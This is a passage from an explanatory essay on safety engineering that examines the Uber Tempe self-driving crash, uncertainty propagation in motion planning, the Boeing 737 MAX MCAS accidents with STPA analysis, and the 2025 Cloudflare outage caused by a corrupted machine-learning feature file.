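Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies like this one. About six seconds before the impact, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she kept her phone, and she looked up again about one second before it. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber, which filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the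 recordings and had no effective measures against the complacency that automation tends to produce.

The Volvo had another safeguard, its own emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had set it to switch off whenever their software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, assuming the sensors worked ideally.

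### What was in doubt and what reached the planner

The software measured Herzberg's position throughout but never settled on what she was or where she would go next. The NTSB's timeline gives labels without probabilities, so it doesn't show how close the alternatives were. Still, a label that switches several times in about a second is a sign of doubt. In the design the NTSB describes, the software based each prediction on the current label as if that label were certain.

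The loss of her tracking history probably did more harm. Her successive positions would have shown that she was moving across the road towards the car's lane, even if the software could not identify her. But each time the software changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

The software also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's observed speed and direction, and only if the label "pedestrian" stayed the same. Yet people at Uber knew about this hazard, because the company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered them.

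Other driving systems lose information about uncertainty at the same interface. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes two common causes. Perception software uses thresholds to discard uncertain detections, and tracking software keeps only one match between each new detection and an earlier one. Engineers can avoid this by passing on a neural network's internal representation of the scene instead of a list of labelled objects. But that representation is harder to inspect, and replacing one module may require retraining the whole system.

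### Carrying every possibility forward

An example with invented numbers shows how much a single label can hide. Suppose a classifier divides its confidence among three classes, and the engineers know how often objects of each class cross the car's path:

| Class | Probability of the class | Chance of crossing, given the class | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Bicycle | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.105 |
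| Other | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 |

The products add up to 0.238, so the chance of a crossing is about 24 percent. "Vehicle" is the likeliest class, but it is more likely to be wrong than right. If perception passes on only that label, the planner works with a 2 percent chance of a crossing. A planner that slows down for anything above 5 percent would then keep its speed, though it would have slowed down at 24 percent.

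The general rule for an uncertain input X and a later result Y is:

P(Y = y) = Σ P(X = x) × P(Y = y | X = x)

The sum runs over every possible value x, and for a continuous quantity such as position it becomes an integral. Putting only the most likely input, or the average input, through the function usually gives a different answer. For example, if an object is equally likely to be two metres to the left or right of the car's path, its average position is in the middle of the path. A planner that used the average would brake for an object in the path, even though the object cannot be there.

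The rule also depends on the second column of probabilities, the chance of crossing for each class. Uber's software treated vehicles and bicycles as keeping to their lanes and "other" objects as standing still. This makes the chance of crossing close to zero for every class, so any weighted average is also close to zero. Passing on the class probabilities would therefore not have been enough in Tempe without better assumptions about how each class moves.

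A real scene has too many combinations of class, position and speed to list in a table, so Monte Carlo sampling replaces the sum over all combinations with repeated random draws. The engineer draws a class according to its probability, then a position and a speed, and runs the prediction and planning code as though those values were true. The share of runs in which the object enters the car's path estimates the chance that it will. The method doesn't require a formula for what the code does, so it works even when the code has many thresholds.

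For a true chance p and N independent runs, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). With a chance of 24 percent and 1,000 runs, the error is about 1.3 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many runs. Rare events are harder to estimate. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 runs will miss the event 37 percent of the time. Importance sampling helps by drawing dangerous cases more often than they occur and giving each less weight in the average.

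Darkness can make both the class and the position of an object harder to judge, so drawing the two errors independently will produce too few runs in which both are large. Each simulated future also needs to keep one class from start to finish. If the code drew a new class at every time step, a simulated object would keep switching between car and bicycle, much as the system's label for Herzberg did.

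### Tests with forecasters and planners

Early research on this problem in driving focused on forecasting. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) cited the Tempe crash as a death caused partly by treating perception as certain. Most forecasting programs then used only the most likely position and speed of each object. The researchers tested one of them, Trajectron++, on recorded traffic with a realistic detector and tracker. For forecasts three seconds ahead, the region that should have contained a vehicle's true position 99 percent of the time did so only about 21 percent of the time. Their own version, which took the tracker's uncertainty into account, raised this to 67 percent.

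The researchers gave the forecaster the uncertainty as an extra input, but it learned to ignore this input because standard training rewards narrow predictions. It began using the input only after they added a penalty for overconfidence. A connection from one module to another therefore doesn't prove that the second one uses the data it receives.

Better forecasts don't necessarily lead to better driving. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* using nuPlan, a benchmark that starts from recorded traffic and simulates what follows. Their tests were closed-loop, meaning each decision by the planner changed the situation it faced next, and the simulated traffic reacted to the car.

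They gave the same planner three different forecasters. Trajectron++ used only the positions and motion of other vehicles. HAICU, a very similar network, also took in class probabilities. The third forecaster simply assumed that every vehicle would keep its current speed and direction. The planner kept the car out of the region that, according to the forecast, would contain each other vehicle with a chosen probability. The researchers ran it with forecasts of three and eight seconds:

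| Forecaster | Overall score, 3 s | Overall score, 8 s | Progress along route, 8 s | Time to collision, 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 1.19 s |
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 2.52 s |
| Constant velocity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1.69 s |

Higher is better in every column. The overall scores have standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06, so HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ is clear with eight-second forecasts but uncertain with three-second ones. Its lead over the constant-velocity forecaster could be due to chance at both forecast lengths.

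The experiment provides only indirect evidence, because nuPlan contains no class probabilities. HAICU was trained on a different dataset that includes them, but it could not receive any during the driving test. The experiment therefore compares forecasters trained with and without class probabilities. It doesn't measure what happens when a running system passes its uncertainty to the planner.

HAICU's advantage over Trajectron++ was that it gave more probability to what actually happened. Shah and colleagues attribute HAICU's result to better calibration, but this is doubtful because their own figures show the same calibration error, 0.13, for both networks on the eight-second nuPlan forecasts. HAICU's best guesses were worse, with an average error of 5.70 metres, compared with 4.71 for Trajectron++. A planner that uses the whole distribution can evidently drive better with a forecaster whose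 best guesses are worse.

The researchers then deliberately distorted the forecasts by multiplying the covariance, a measure of how widely the predicted positions spread, by factors from one quarter to five. A factor of 4 doubles the width of the spread. With HAICU, factors of 3 and 5 lowered the overall score from 0.73 to 0.64, because the planner had to avoid a larger area than necessary. A factor of one third raised the score to 0.77, a difference within the margin of error. With Trajectron++, the score fell from 0.56 to 0.43 at a factor of 4, and the results followed no steady pattern. Overstating uncertainty can therefore worsen a planner's performance even when the forecast positions are unchanged.

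### Finding the doubt that matters

A driving system has thousands of uncertain quantities, and engineers can't reduce them all. Variance-based sensitivity indices show which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty of a result. The index of an input X_i is:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

To compute the index for an input X_i, an analyst fixes X_i at one value, averages the result over all other inputs, and repeats this for other values of X_i. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of the result. If Y = X₁ + 3X₂, and the inputs are independent and each have variance V, then the variance of Y is V + 9V = 10V, so X₁ accounts for 10 percent and X₂ for 90 percent. Halving the spread of X₁ would barely change the spread of Y.

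The same calculation works for the invented road object. Whether it crosses is a yes-or-no result with a variance of 0.238 × 0.762, or 0.181. Learning its class would change the chance of crossing to 0.02, 0.30 or 0.50, and the weighted variance of those three values is 0.038. The class accounts for only 21 percent of the uncertainty. The rest comes from not knowing what an object of a known class will do, which a perfect classifier would not reduce but tracking the object's movement might.

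These indices can miss inputs that matter only in combination. If Y = X₁ × X₂ and each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, fixing either input leaves the average of Y at zero, so both indices are zero even though the two inputs together determine Y completely. A second measure, the total index, includes such interactions and is 100 percent for both inputs.

Variance is also an imperfect guide to decisions, because the best action may stay the same even when uncertainty is large. The value of information measures how much better the expected outcome would be if the system resolved its doubt before acting. Suppose the delay from slowing down counts as a loss of 1 unit, and keeping speed leads to a loss of 20 units if the object crosses. Slowing down is then the better choice when the chance of crossing is above 5 percent. At 23.8 percent, keeping speed has an expected loss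 of 4.8 units, so the car should slow down.

If the car could learn the class first, it would keep its speed for a vehicle, at an expected cost of 0.4 units, and slow down for anything else. The average cost would be 0.40 × 0.4 + 0.60 × 1 = 0.76 units. Knowing the class is therefore worth 0.24 units, and the car should not wait to find out if waiting costs more than that. If keeping speed costs 100 units when the object crosses, the car should slow down even for a confirmed vehicle, so knowing the class is worth nothing. Uber's software could likewise have slowed the car without determining what Herzberg was.

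Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, built a driving system around this idea. The car drives with a small onboard model and can ask a larger model in the cloud about objects it doesn't recognise, but each request takes time. Before asking, the system samples plausible positions for the obstacles and runs its planner on each version of the scene. It then computes what the researchers call the expected planning gain:

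expected planning gain = average of (current planning cost − cost in the sampled scene) / current planning cost

The planning penalty rises when the car strays from its intended path or needs large or abrupt control inputs. The system sends a request only if the gain outweighs the burden of asking and the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle. On a simulated road with four unknown objects, the system sent two requests, while a version that sent one every five seconds made four. The car finished in 22.4 seconds on average, compared with 24.1 on the fixed schedule and 25.9 without requests.

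In further simulations, the method was slightly slower than the fixed schedule with zero or one unknown objects, and faster with two. At a simulated crossroads with a moving unknown vehicle, it finished 26 percent sooner because a well-timed request let the car overtake.

The formula has a weakness that matters for a case like Tempe. Chen and colleagues start from a cautious scene in which unknown objects are treated as obstacles, so resolving a doubt usually makes the path easier. If the starting scene wrongly left out a hazard, discovering it would raise the planning cost and make the gain negative, so the formula would not prompt the system to ask. The screening step that comes first can also miss unknown objects. It flagged only 61 percent of them in test images containing new kinds of objects.

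### Whether carrying doubt makes a planner too cautious

Many engineers would object that a planner that accounts for every doubt will be too slow to compute or too cautious to drive, and there is good evidence for this. In Chen and colleagues' crossroads scenario, the car that never queried the cloud treated both unknown objects as obstacles, found no feasible path and failed every time. Widening the forecasts in the nuPlan study also lowered scores. Unnecessary braking can also be dangerous. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although rear-end collisions have other causes as well.

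Uber added the one-second pause to its software because of the same concern. The pause reduced false alarms by delaying the reaction to every emergency, including real ones. After the crash, Uber removed it and reported no increase in false alarms. This result is only partly reassuring, because by then the company was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

The objection is strongest against planners that treat every possibility as certain instead of weighing each one by its probability. In the nuPlan study with eight-second forecasts, the car made more progress and kept a longer time to collision with HAICU than with Trajectron++. Computing time is limited, but engineers can run the large Monte Carlo studies before deployment and save the car's own computing for the few objects near its path.

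Some of the most useful changes need little extra computation. Uber's revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. When Uber simulated the crash with this version, the software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. The NTSB's list of changes doesn't include passing class probabilities to the planner.

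A planner can also match the strength of its response to the strength of the evidence. Hard braking at 45 mph needs a good reason, but slowing gently does little harm, and the car can speed up again if there turns out to be no hazard. The Uber car was 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before it hit Herzberg. Based on arithmetic from NTSB's figures, if the car had slowed from then on at 2 metres per second squared, less than a third of the software's braking limit, it would have reached that point at about 23 mph instead of 39. It would also have arrived about a second later, giving Herzberg more time to cross.

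## The Boeing 737 MAX: what designers assumed and pilots did not know

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on March 10, 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. According to Flightradar24, the second crash led to a worldwide grounding of the MAX that lasted 20 months. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The software was conventional automation, not AI, but the crashes are a clear, documented case of a hazard analysis that rested on an untested assumption about operators. Designers of systems that contain AI often make the same assumption, as Uber did when it relied on its safety driver in Tempe.

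### One bad sensor

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the engine housings tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

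KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, follows the Lion Air fault from its origin. The day before the crash, an engineer replaced the left sensor because of recurring speed and altitude warnings. The new sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. This one error had several effects:

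- The stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and kept going.
- The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were too low, and alerts reported that they disagreed with the first officer's.
- Once the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time.
- When the pilots used their trim switches to tilt the stabilizer back, this reset MCAS, and it could act again five seconds later.

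The alerts had a common cause, but to the pilots they looked like several separate failures, and none showed that the sensor was the source. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain countered each push until he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. Near the end, the force on the control column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory maximum of 75, but this was not enough to hold the aircraft's altitude.

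On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The NTSB attributes this to an object, most likely a bird, knocking off the sensor's vane. The crew apparently switched off the stabilizer's electric motor, as the emergency procedure required, but the plane was already trimmed so far nose-down that they had to keep pulling back on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder showed electric trim working again, and MCAS then activated again.

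Investigators disagree about how much to blame the crew. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* reports that the Ethiopian authorities named MCAS alone as the probable cause, while the NTSB wanted the crew's handling included. The dispute changes little for a hazard analyst, because if a design is safe only when the crew handles a failure well, someone needs evidence of how crews actually handle it.

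### What Boeing assumed

Boeing did consider that MCAS might activate by mistake. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report with recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists what the company assumed pilots would do. The assumptions followed FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. The flights went differently:

| Assumption | What happened |
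|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise the stabilizer's movement | It stopped and started, unlike an ordinary runaway, and the stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel |
| They would respond within 3 seconds | They pulled back on the column about that fast, but one crew needed 3 minutes 40 seconds to find a way to stop the movement, and the next crew never did |
| They would promptly trim away the extra force | The Lion Air first officer's trim inputs were too short |
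| They would follow a memorised procedure | The accident crew worked on the checklist for unreliable airspeed, not the one for a runaway stabilizer |

The crew that needed 3 minutes 40 seconds had flown the same Lion Air aircraft the evening before the crash. Their time and the assumed 3 seconds measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. Pilots can react quickly to a heavy control column, but working out why it is heavy takes them much longer. Boeing's analysis treated the two as almost the same step.

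In Boeing's simulator tests, engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, but they did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots got no stick shaker and no disagreement alerts. The tests also used a movement of 0.6 degrees, the original maximum for a single MCAS movement. Boeing later raised that maximum to 2.5 degrees at low speed, and two uncorrected movements of that size were enough to reach the stabilizer's nose-down limit.

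According to KNKT, engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation but judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots would fully undo each movement before the next. Boeing therefore misjudged the severity of the scenario that destroyed both aircraft.

Boeing classified a mistaken activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". For a major failure, the rules did not require a fault tree, which works back from a bad outcome to combinations of causes, or a failure modes and effects analysis, which works forward from each part's possible failures. The assumption about pilots led to this milder classification, which removed the need for analyses that might have exposed the single sensor as a weakness.

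Whether a single sensor was reliable enough depended on how pilots would respond if it failed. KNKT estimates that a sensor failed about once per million flight hours, based on one failure in a fleet that had flown roughly 500,000 hours with two sensors per aircraft. The limit per flight hour is 1 in 100,000 for a major failure and 1 in 10 million for a hazardous one, so a single sensor met the first limit but not the second. An estimate from one failure is very rough. The whole 737 fleet had 25 stick-shaker activations around take-off, mostly from sensor failures, in more than 240 million flight hours, which suggests a rate nearer 1 in 10 million.

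KNKT points out that this kind of analysis leaves human error out of the probabilities, even where the crew is the safeguard. Adding it takes one multiplication:

crash rate = rate of mistaken activation × chance that the crew fails to recover

Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure may occur only about once per billion flight hours. If the sensor fails once per million hours, at most 1 crew in 1,000 may fail to recover; if it fails once per 10 million hours, the limit is 1 in 100. Two of the three crews in the accident reports crashed. If each crew had a 1 in 100 chance of failing to recover, independently of the others, two crashes among three crews would happen about 3 times in 10,000. Two of the crews flew the same aircraft for the same airline, so they were not fully independent, but the assumed crew reliability still looks far too high.

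### What the pilots did not know

No one had told the Lion Air pilots that MCAS existed. From March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving it out of the pilots' manual and out of the list of differences from earlier 737s, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS ran in the background, that crews would not normally encounter it, and that the existing procedure would cover any malfunction.

People who supervise automation rely on a mental model of what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Engineers use the term mode confusion for cases where a person thinks the machine is doing one thing and it is doing another. The 737 already had a function, the Speed Trim System, that sometimes moved the stabilizer during manual flight, and KNKT thinks pilots could have mistaken MCAS for it. A pilot who made that mistake would have had little reason to expect the nose to drop again five seconds after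 each correction.

Boeing's certified design included one alert that would have pointed to the sensor, an "AOA DISAGREE" message shown when the two angle readings differed. But a subcontractor's software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed this before the MAX entered service. When Boeing found out, it decided that the omission was not a safety problem and scheduled the correction for the next display update.

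The message would not have stopped MCAS. It would probably have helped the mechanics more than the pilots, because its maintenance procedure includes checking the angle readings, unlike the procedures for the other alerts. A pilot trained on earlier 737s would have expected the message if the sensors disagreed, and could have taken its absence as a sign that they agreed.

Pilots also did not pass on knowledge that had kept the aircraft flying. After landing in Jakarta, the crew of the previous Lion Air flight reported the airspeed and altitude alerts, but not the stick shaker, the runaway stabilizer or the fact that they had stopped the nose-down movement by switching off the electric trim. The engineer cleaned and tested the air-pressure lines, found nothing more to fix and released the aircraft. The next morning's captain handed over control without telling the first officer how much trimming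 the aircraft needed.

Telling pilots about MCAS was not enough to prevent the second crash. According to the NTSB, Boeing had informed all MAX operators four months earlier. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim and took sustained force to fly.

### STPA: safety as a problem of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such hazards before an accident. It puts into practice Nancy Leveson's view that safety depends on controlling how components interact. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps:

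1. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process, with which commands, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, they ask when giving it, not giving it, mistiming it or stopping it at the wrong moment would lead to a hazard.
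4. They work out scenarios that could cause each unsafe command, or cause a safe command to have no effect.

The control structure consists of loops in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller has a process model, which is its current picture of the process, and a control algorithm, which chooses commands based on that picture. For a person, the process model is a mental model and the algorithm is a procedure or habit. If the process model is wrong, the controller can issue a dangerous command even when the algorithm works as designed.

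Thomas (2024) illustrates this with a spacecraft about to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, the sensors register a touchdown, and the computer's process model changes to "on the ground". While the craft is still in the air, the computer switches off the thrusters, which would have been the right command if the model had been correct.

The MAX had two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, MCAS controlled the stabilizer with feedback from one angle sensor. In the outer loop, the pilots controlled the aircraft, including the stabilizer, with feedback from displays, alerts and the feel of the controls. Setting the pictures next to the facts shows where they came apart on the Lion Air flight:

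| | Actual state | MCAS's process model | Feedback to the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Not near a stall | Too high | A stall warning, but no angle display |
| Left angle sensor | About 21 degrees off | Correct, as nothing compared it with the right one | No alert |
| Source of the nose-down movement | MCAS | Not represented | Nothing that identified MCAS |

The second row shows a blind spot shared by both controllers, since neither the software nor the crew had any feedback about the sensor's accuracy.

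Step 3 is the most mechanical part of STPA. The handbook allows four ways for a command to be unsafe, and for MCAS's nose-down command they look like this:

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | MCAS does nothing although the angle really is too high |
| Given when harmful | MCAS lowers the nose although the angle is normal |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | MCAS acts again before the pilots have undone its last movement |
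| Stopped too soon or applied too long | MCAS moves the stabilizer so far that pulling on the column can't hold the nose up |

Boeing's redesign after the crashes addresses the last three rows almost one by one. MCAS now stays off if the two sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more, it acts only once each time the angle rises, and it can't move the stabilizer further than pilots can counter with the column.

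This fit is easy to find in hindsight and doesn't prove that STPA would have saved the aircraft. Boeing's staff had already thought of repeated activation. STPA's more relevant difference is that, under its handbook, analysts should assume the worst case and keep an unsafe command on the list even if a skilled pilot would probably recover. That rule would have kept repeated activation under consideration, but managers would still have had to decide whether it justified a second sensor.

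STPA also has limits. It produces no probabilities, so it can't rank scenarios by how often they will occur. The control structure usually leaves out purely physical interactions, such as fire spreading between neighbouring parts. Step 4 relies on the analysts' imagination. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly because new users get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Thomas is one of the method's main developers, so this is good evidence that ordinary STPA analyses can miss scenarios, although it doesn't show how many.

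### Applying the loop to AI

The control loop also applies to systems with learned models. In the warehouse example, the decision rule is a controller, its command is "raise the barrier", and its feedback is the classifier's label. The command is unsafe when a person is in the lane. Step 4 is then to work out how the rule's picture of the lane could be "clear" when the lane is not.

One answer is that the classifier may give a wrong label with high confidence. An analyst can record this without knowing anything about grey coats and derive a requirement from it, such as that the barrier must not rise on the evidence of one sensor. But the analyst can't learn from STPA which inputs will produce the wrong label or how often, and has to test the classifier itself to find out.

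Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, take a related approach to teams of people and AI, though their method isn't STPA. They draw the person and the AI as parallel cycles of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and mark each point where one passes information to the other. At each point, analysts ask about the AI's accuracy, bias, variability, stability, robustness and handling of uncertainty, and whether the person will use the output as the designers intended.

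The paper's example is an invented AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. When a pilot asks for an unplanned landing, the recommended sequence may keep changing, or the controller may not understand it in time. If this happens often, the controller may start to ignore the AI even when it is right, or accept its recommendations without understanding them. Because the same technical fault can lead to opposite errors, designers can't correct for it by simply telling people to trust the AI more or less. The paper demonstrates the method on this one case and doesn't test whether it finds more hazards than other methods.

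### Finding out what operators don't know

In its 2019 report, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The most direct was that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond promptly and correctly to a failure should study the effect of every alert that might accompany it. The NTSB also asked for proven methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit tools that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts sound at once. Its chairman said investigators had found "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what crews experienced.

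An instructor can find such gaps by stopping a simulation at an unannounced moment, blanking the displays and questioning the crew. The best-known version of this method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Its questions cover what the operators have noticed, what they think it means and what they expect to happen next. For the MAX, an instructor might stop a minute after the flaps retract and ask which airspeed display is right, what is moving the stabilizer and what will happen after the pilot releases the trim switch. The instructor can then check the answers against the simulator's record.

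Asking for a confidence rating with each answer shows whether people know what they don't know. Suppose 40 pilots gave these invented results:

| Question | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which airspeed display is reliable? | 50% | 55% |
| What is moving the stabilizer? | 20% | 75% |

The pilots know that they know little about the airspeed, and they will probably look for more information. The stabilizer is the more dangerous problem because most of the pilots are wrong about it and fairly sure they are right. A clearer display would help with the airspeed, but correcting their belief about the stabilizer needs training or an alert that contradicts it.

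Freezing has drawbacks. It tests what people can remember and put into words, and a pilot may fly correctly without being able to say why. The questions can also alert the crew to things they would otherwise have missed, so later answers may look better than they should.

Rehearsing a failure tests how people respond to it. The instructor introduces the original fault, here a sensor that reads 21 degrees too high, and lets every consequence follow. Boeing's tests introduced only the last consequence, the moving stabilizer. Realistic details also matter. When investigators recreated the Lion Air flight in Boeing's simulator, the pilots said that calls from air traffic control added significantly to their workload. Surprise matters too, because a crew that expects a stabilizer problem will recognise one sooner.

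Rehearsals can expose a bad assumption fairly easily, but confirming a good one takes many crews. If 1 crew in 10 would fail to recover, a test with 3 crews has a 73 percent chance of producing no failures. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 crew in 100 would fail, designers would have to test about 300 crews, and all of them would have to recover. For most systems it is more practical to change the design so that safety doesn't depend on such a high success rate.

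### Showing people an AI's doubt

An AI that helps a person make decisions could report its uncertainty so that the person knows when to check its output. This might reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) argue in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* that people need both an uncertainty estimate and an explanation of the output, especially when they have no time to learn from experience where an AI goes wrong.

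Tomsett and colleagues give the example of a military analyst who uses a model to identify enemy vehicles. A vehicle with a new camouflage pattern should produce high epistemic uncertainty, which tells the analyst to be careful. But the model may also have learned to tell vehicles apart by familiar camouflage patterns that the enemy uses on several types. It can then be wrong while its uncertainty is low, and only an explanation that highlights the camouflage would reveal the problem. Tomsett and colleagues argue for combining uncertainty estimates with explanations but don't test the combination on people.

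Simple arithmetic shows why displaying uncertainty might help, do nothing or do harm. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and marks 30 of them as doubtful. It is right in 15 of those 30 and in 65 of the other 70. A person follows the AI on the unmarked cases and decides the doubtful ones alone:

| Person's correct decisions in the 30 doubtful cases | Correct decisions in all 100 |
|---|---|
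| 21 | 86 |
| 15 | 80 |
| 12 | 77 |

The AI's uncertainty estimates are equally good in all three rows, but the rows differ in whether the person knows something the AI doesn't. Handing a case to the person achieves little if the same fog or missing test result makes it hard for both. The person is more likely to improve the result if they can get new information, for example by ordering another test.

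As in the warehouse, nobody checks the confident mistakes, which here are 5 of the 70 unmarked cases. When doubtful cases are marked, people can assume that an unmarked case is guaranteed to be right, much as pilots could take the absence of the "AOA DISAGREE" message to mean that the sensors agreed.

An experiment on such a display should therefore randomly assign people to see the AI's answers with or without its uncertainty, and record each person's own decision before they see the answer. It should also score the cases where the AI is right separately from those where it is wrong. Otherwise, a display that only makes people reject more advice could appear to improve their judgement, because they would reject more of the AI's errors but also more of its correct answers.

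Designers also have to consider whether people will have time to act on a warning. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) says that when designers overestimate an AI, people may suddenly have to take over work that nobody planned for them, without the time or resources to do it. More warnings can make this worse, as when a few remote staff receive help requests from many driverless cars at once. The Lion Air pilots had plenty of warnings, but they needed one that identified the faulty sensor and enough time to use it.

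## The 2025 Cloudflare outage: tracing one fault through a network

Like the Lion Air pilots, engineers at Cloudflare saw many symptoms on November 18, 2025, but nothing that identified the faulty part. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. That day, visitors to many of those sites got error pages for about three hours. The cause was a database change that spoiled a file used as input by a machine-learning model. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day, so the fault is unusually easy to trace.

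### From a permission change to error pages

Cloudflare's bot-detection model scores each web request on how likely it is to come from a person rather than a program, and website owners can write rules that block requests with low scores. A file lists the features, or traits of a request, that the model uses to make this prediction. Software rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in the network so that the model can keep up with new bots.

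The outage developed in five steps, with times in UTC:

1. At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see details of underlying tables to which they already had implicit access. This was part of a security improvement.
2. The query that builds the feature file asked for a table's columns without specifying which database it meant. It had always returned one set of columns, but now it also returned those of the underlying tables.
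3. The duplicates went into the file, which grew from about 60 features to more than 200.
4. Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles each request, had reserved memory for at most 200 features. The new version of the proxy detected the excess, but its programmers had not told it what to do in that case, so it crashed.
5. Visitors began to see error pages, at 11:20 or 11:28 (Cloudflare gives both times).

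Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but the number of features in it more than tripled, from 60 to more than 200. The company doesn't explain the difference.

The fault was the missing database name in the query, which stayed dormant until the permission change activated it. The oversized file was the resulting error, and the error pages were the failure. A reviewer who looked only at the permission change would have had little reason to object, since it did what the engineers intended. The limit of 200 features also looked generous for a model that used 60. The danger came from an unwritten assumption about what the query would return.

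The failure then spread to services that relied on the proxy, including a data store called Workers KV and a login service called Access. Turnstile, which checks that visitors are human, stopped loading. Cloudflare's customer dashboard used Turnstile on its login page, so customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings. The debugging tools slowed the network further by using large amounts of processing power to add details to each error report.

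Core traffic was mostly back to normal by 14:30, after engineers had distributed an earlier version of the file. Two later posts (Cloudflare, 2026) put the outage at about two hours and ten minutes. But the cascade continued after engineers removed the original fault. A backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard until about 15:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

### A crash and a silent zero

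Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one at the time, and both received the bad file. The new version crashed, while the old one kept running but couldn't calculate bot scores properly and gave every request a score of zero. Websites on the old version with rules that blocked bots therefore blocked large numbers of real people too. Those that didn't use the scores were unaffected.

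The crash did more damage because it took down pages whether or not the owner had written any rules about bots. It was also much easier to notice. An automated test detected it at 11:31, three minutes after the later of the two start times. The old proxy gave wrong scores without producing server errors, so those scores would not have appeared on the chart of server errors that Cloudflare uses to show the course of the outage. The owner of an affected site might have seen a sudden rise in blocked bots and concluded that the filter was stopping an attack.

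The zero was a blind spot at an interface, because a rule that blocks low scores treats "certainly a bot" and "no score available" the same way if both arrive as zero. A separate value for a missing score would have let site owners decide how to handle it.

At 13:05, engineers switched Workers KV and Access to an earlier version of the proxy, which had the same problem with the file but did less harm. A component that keeps running with wrong output can be better than one that stops, as long as somebody knows the output is wrong.

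### Why engineers suspected an attack

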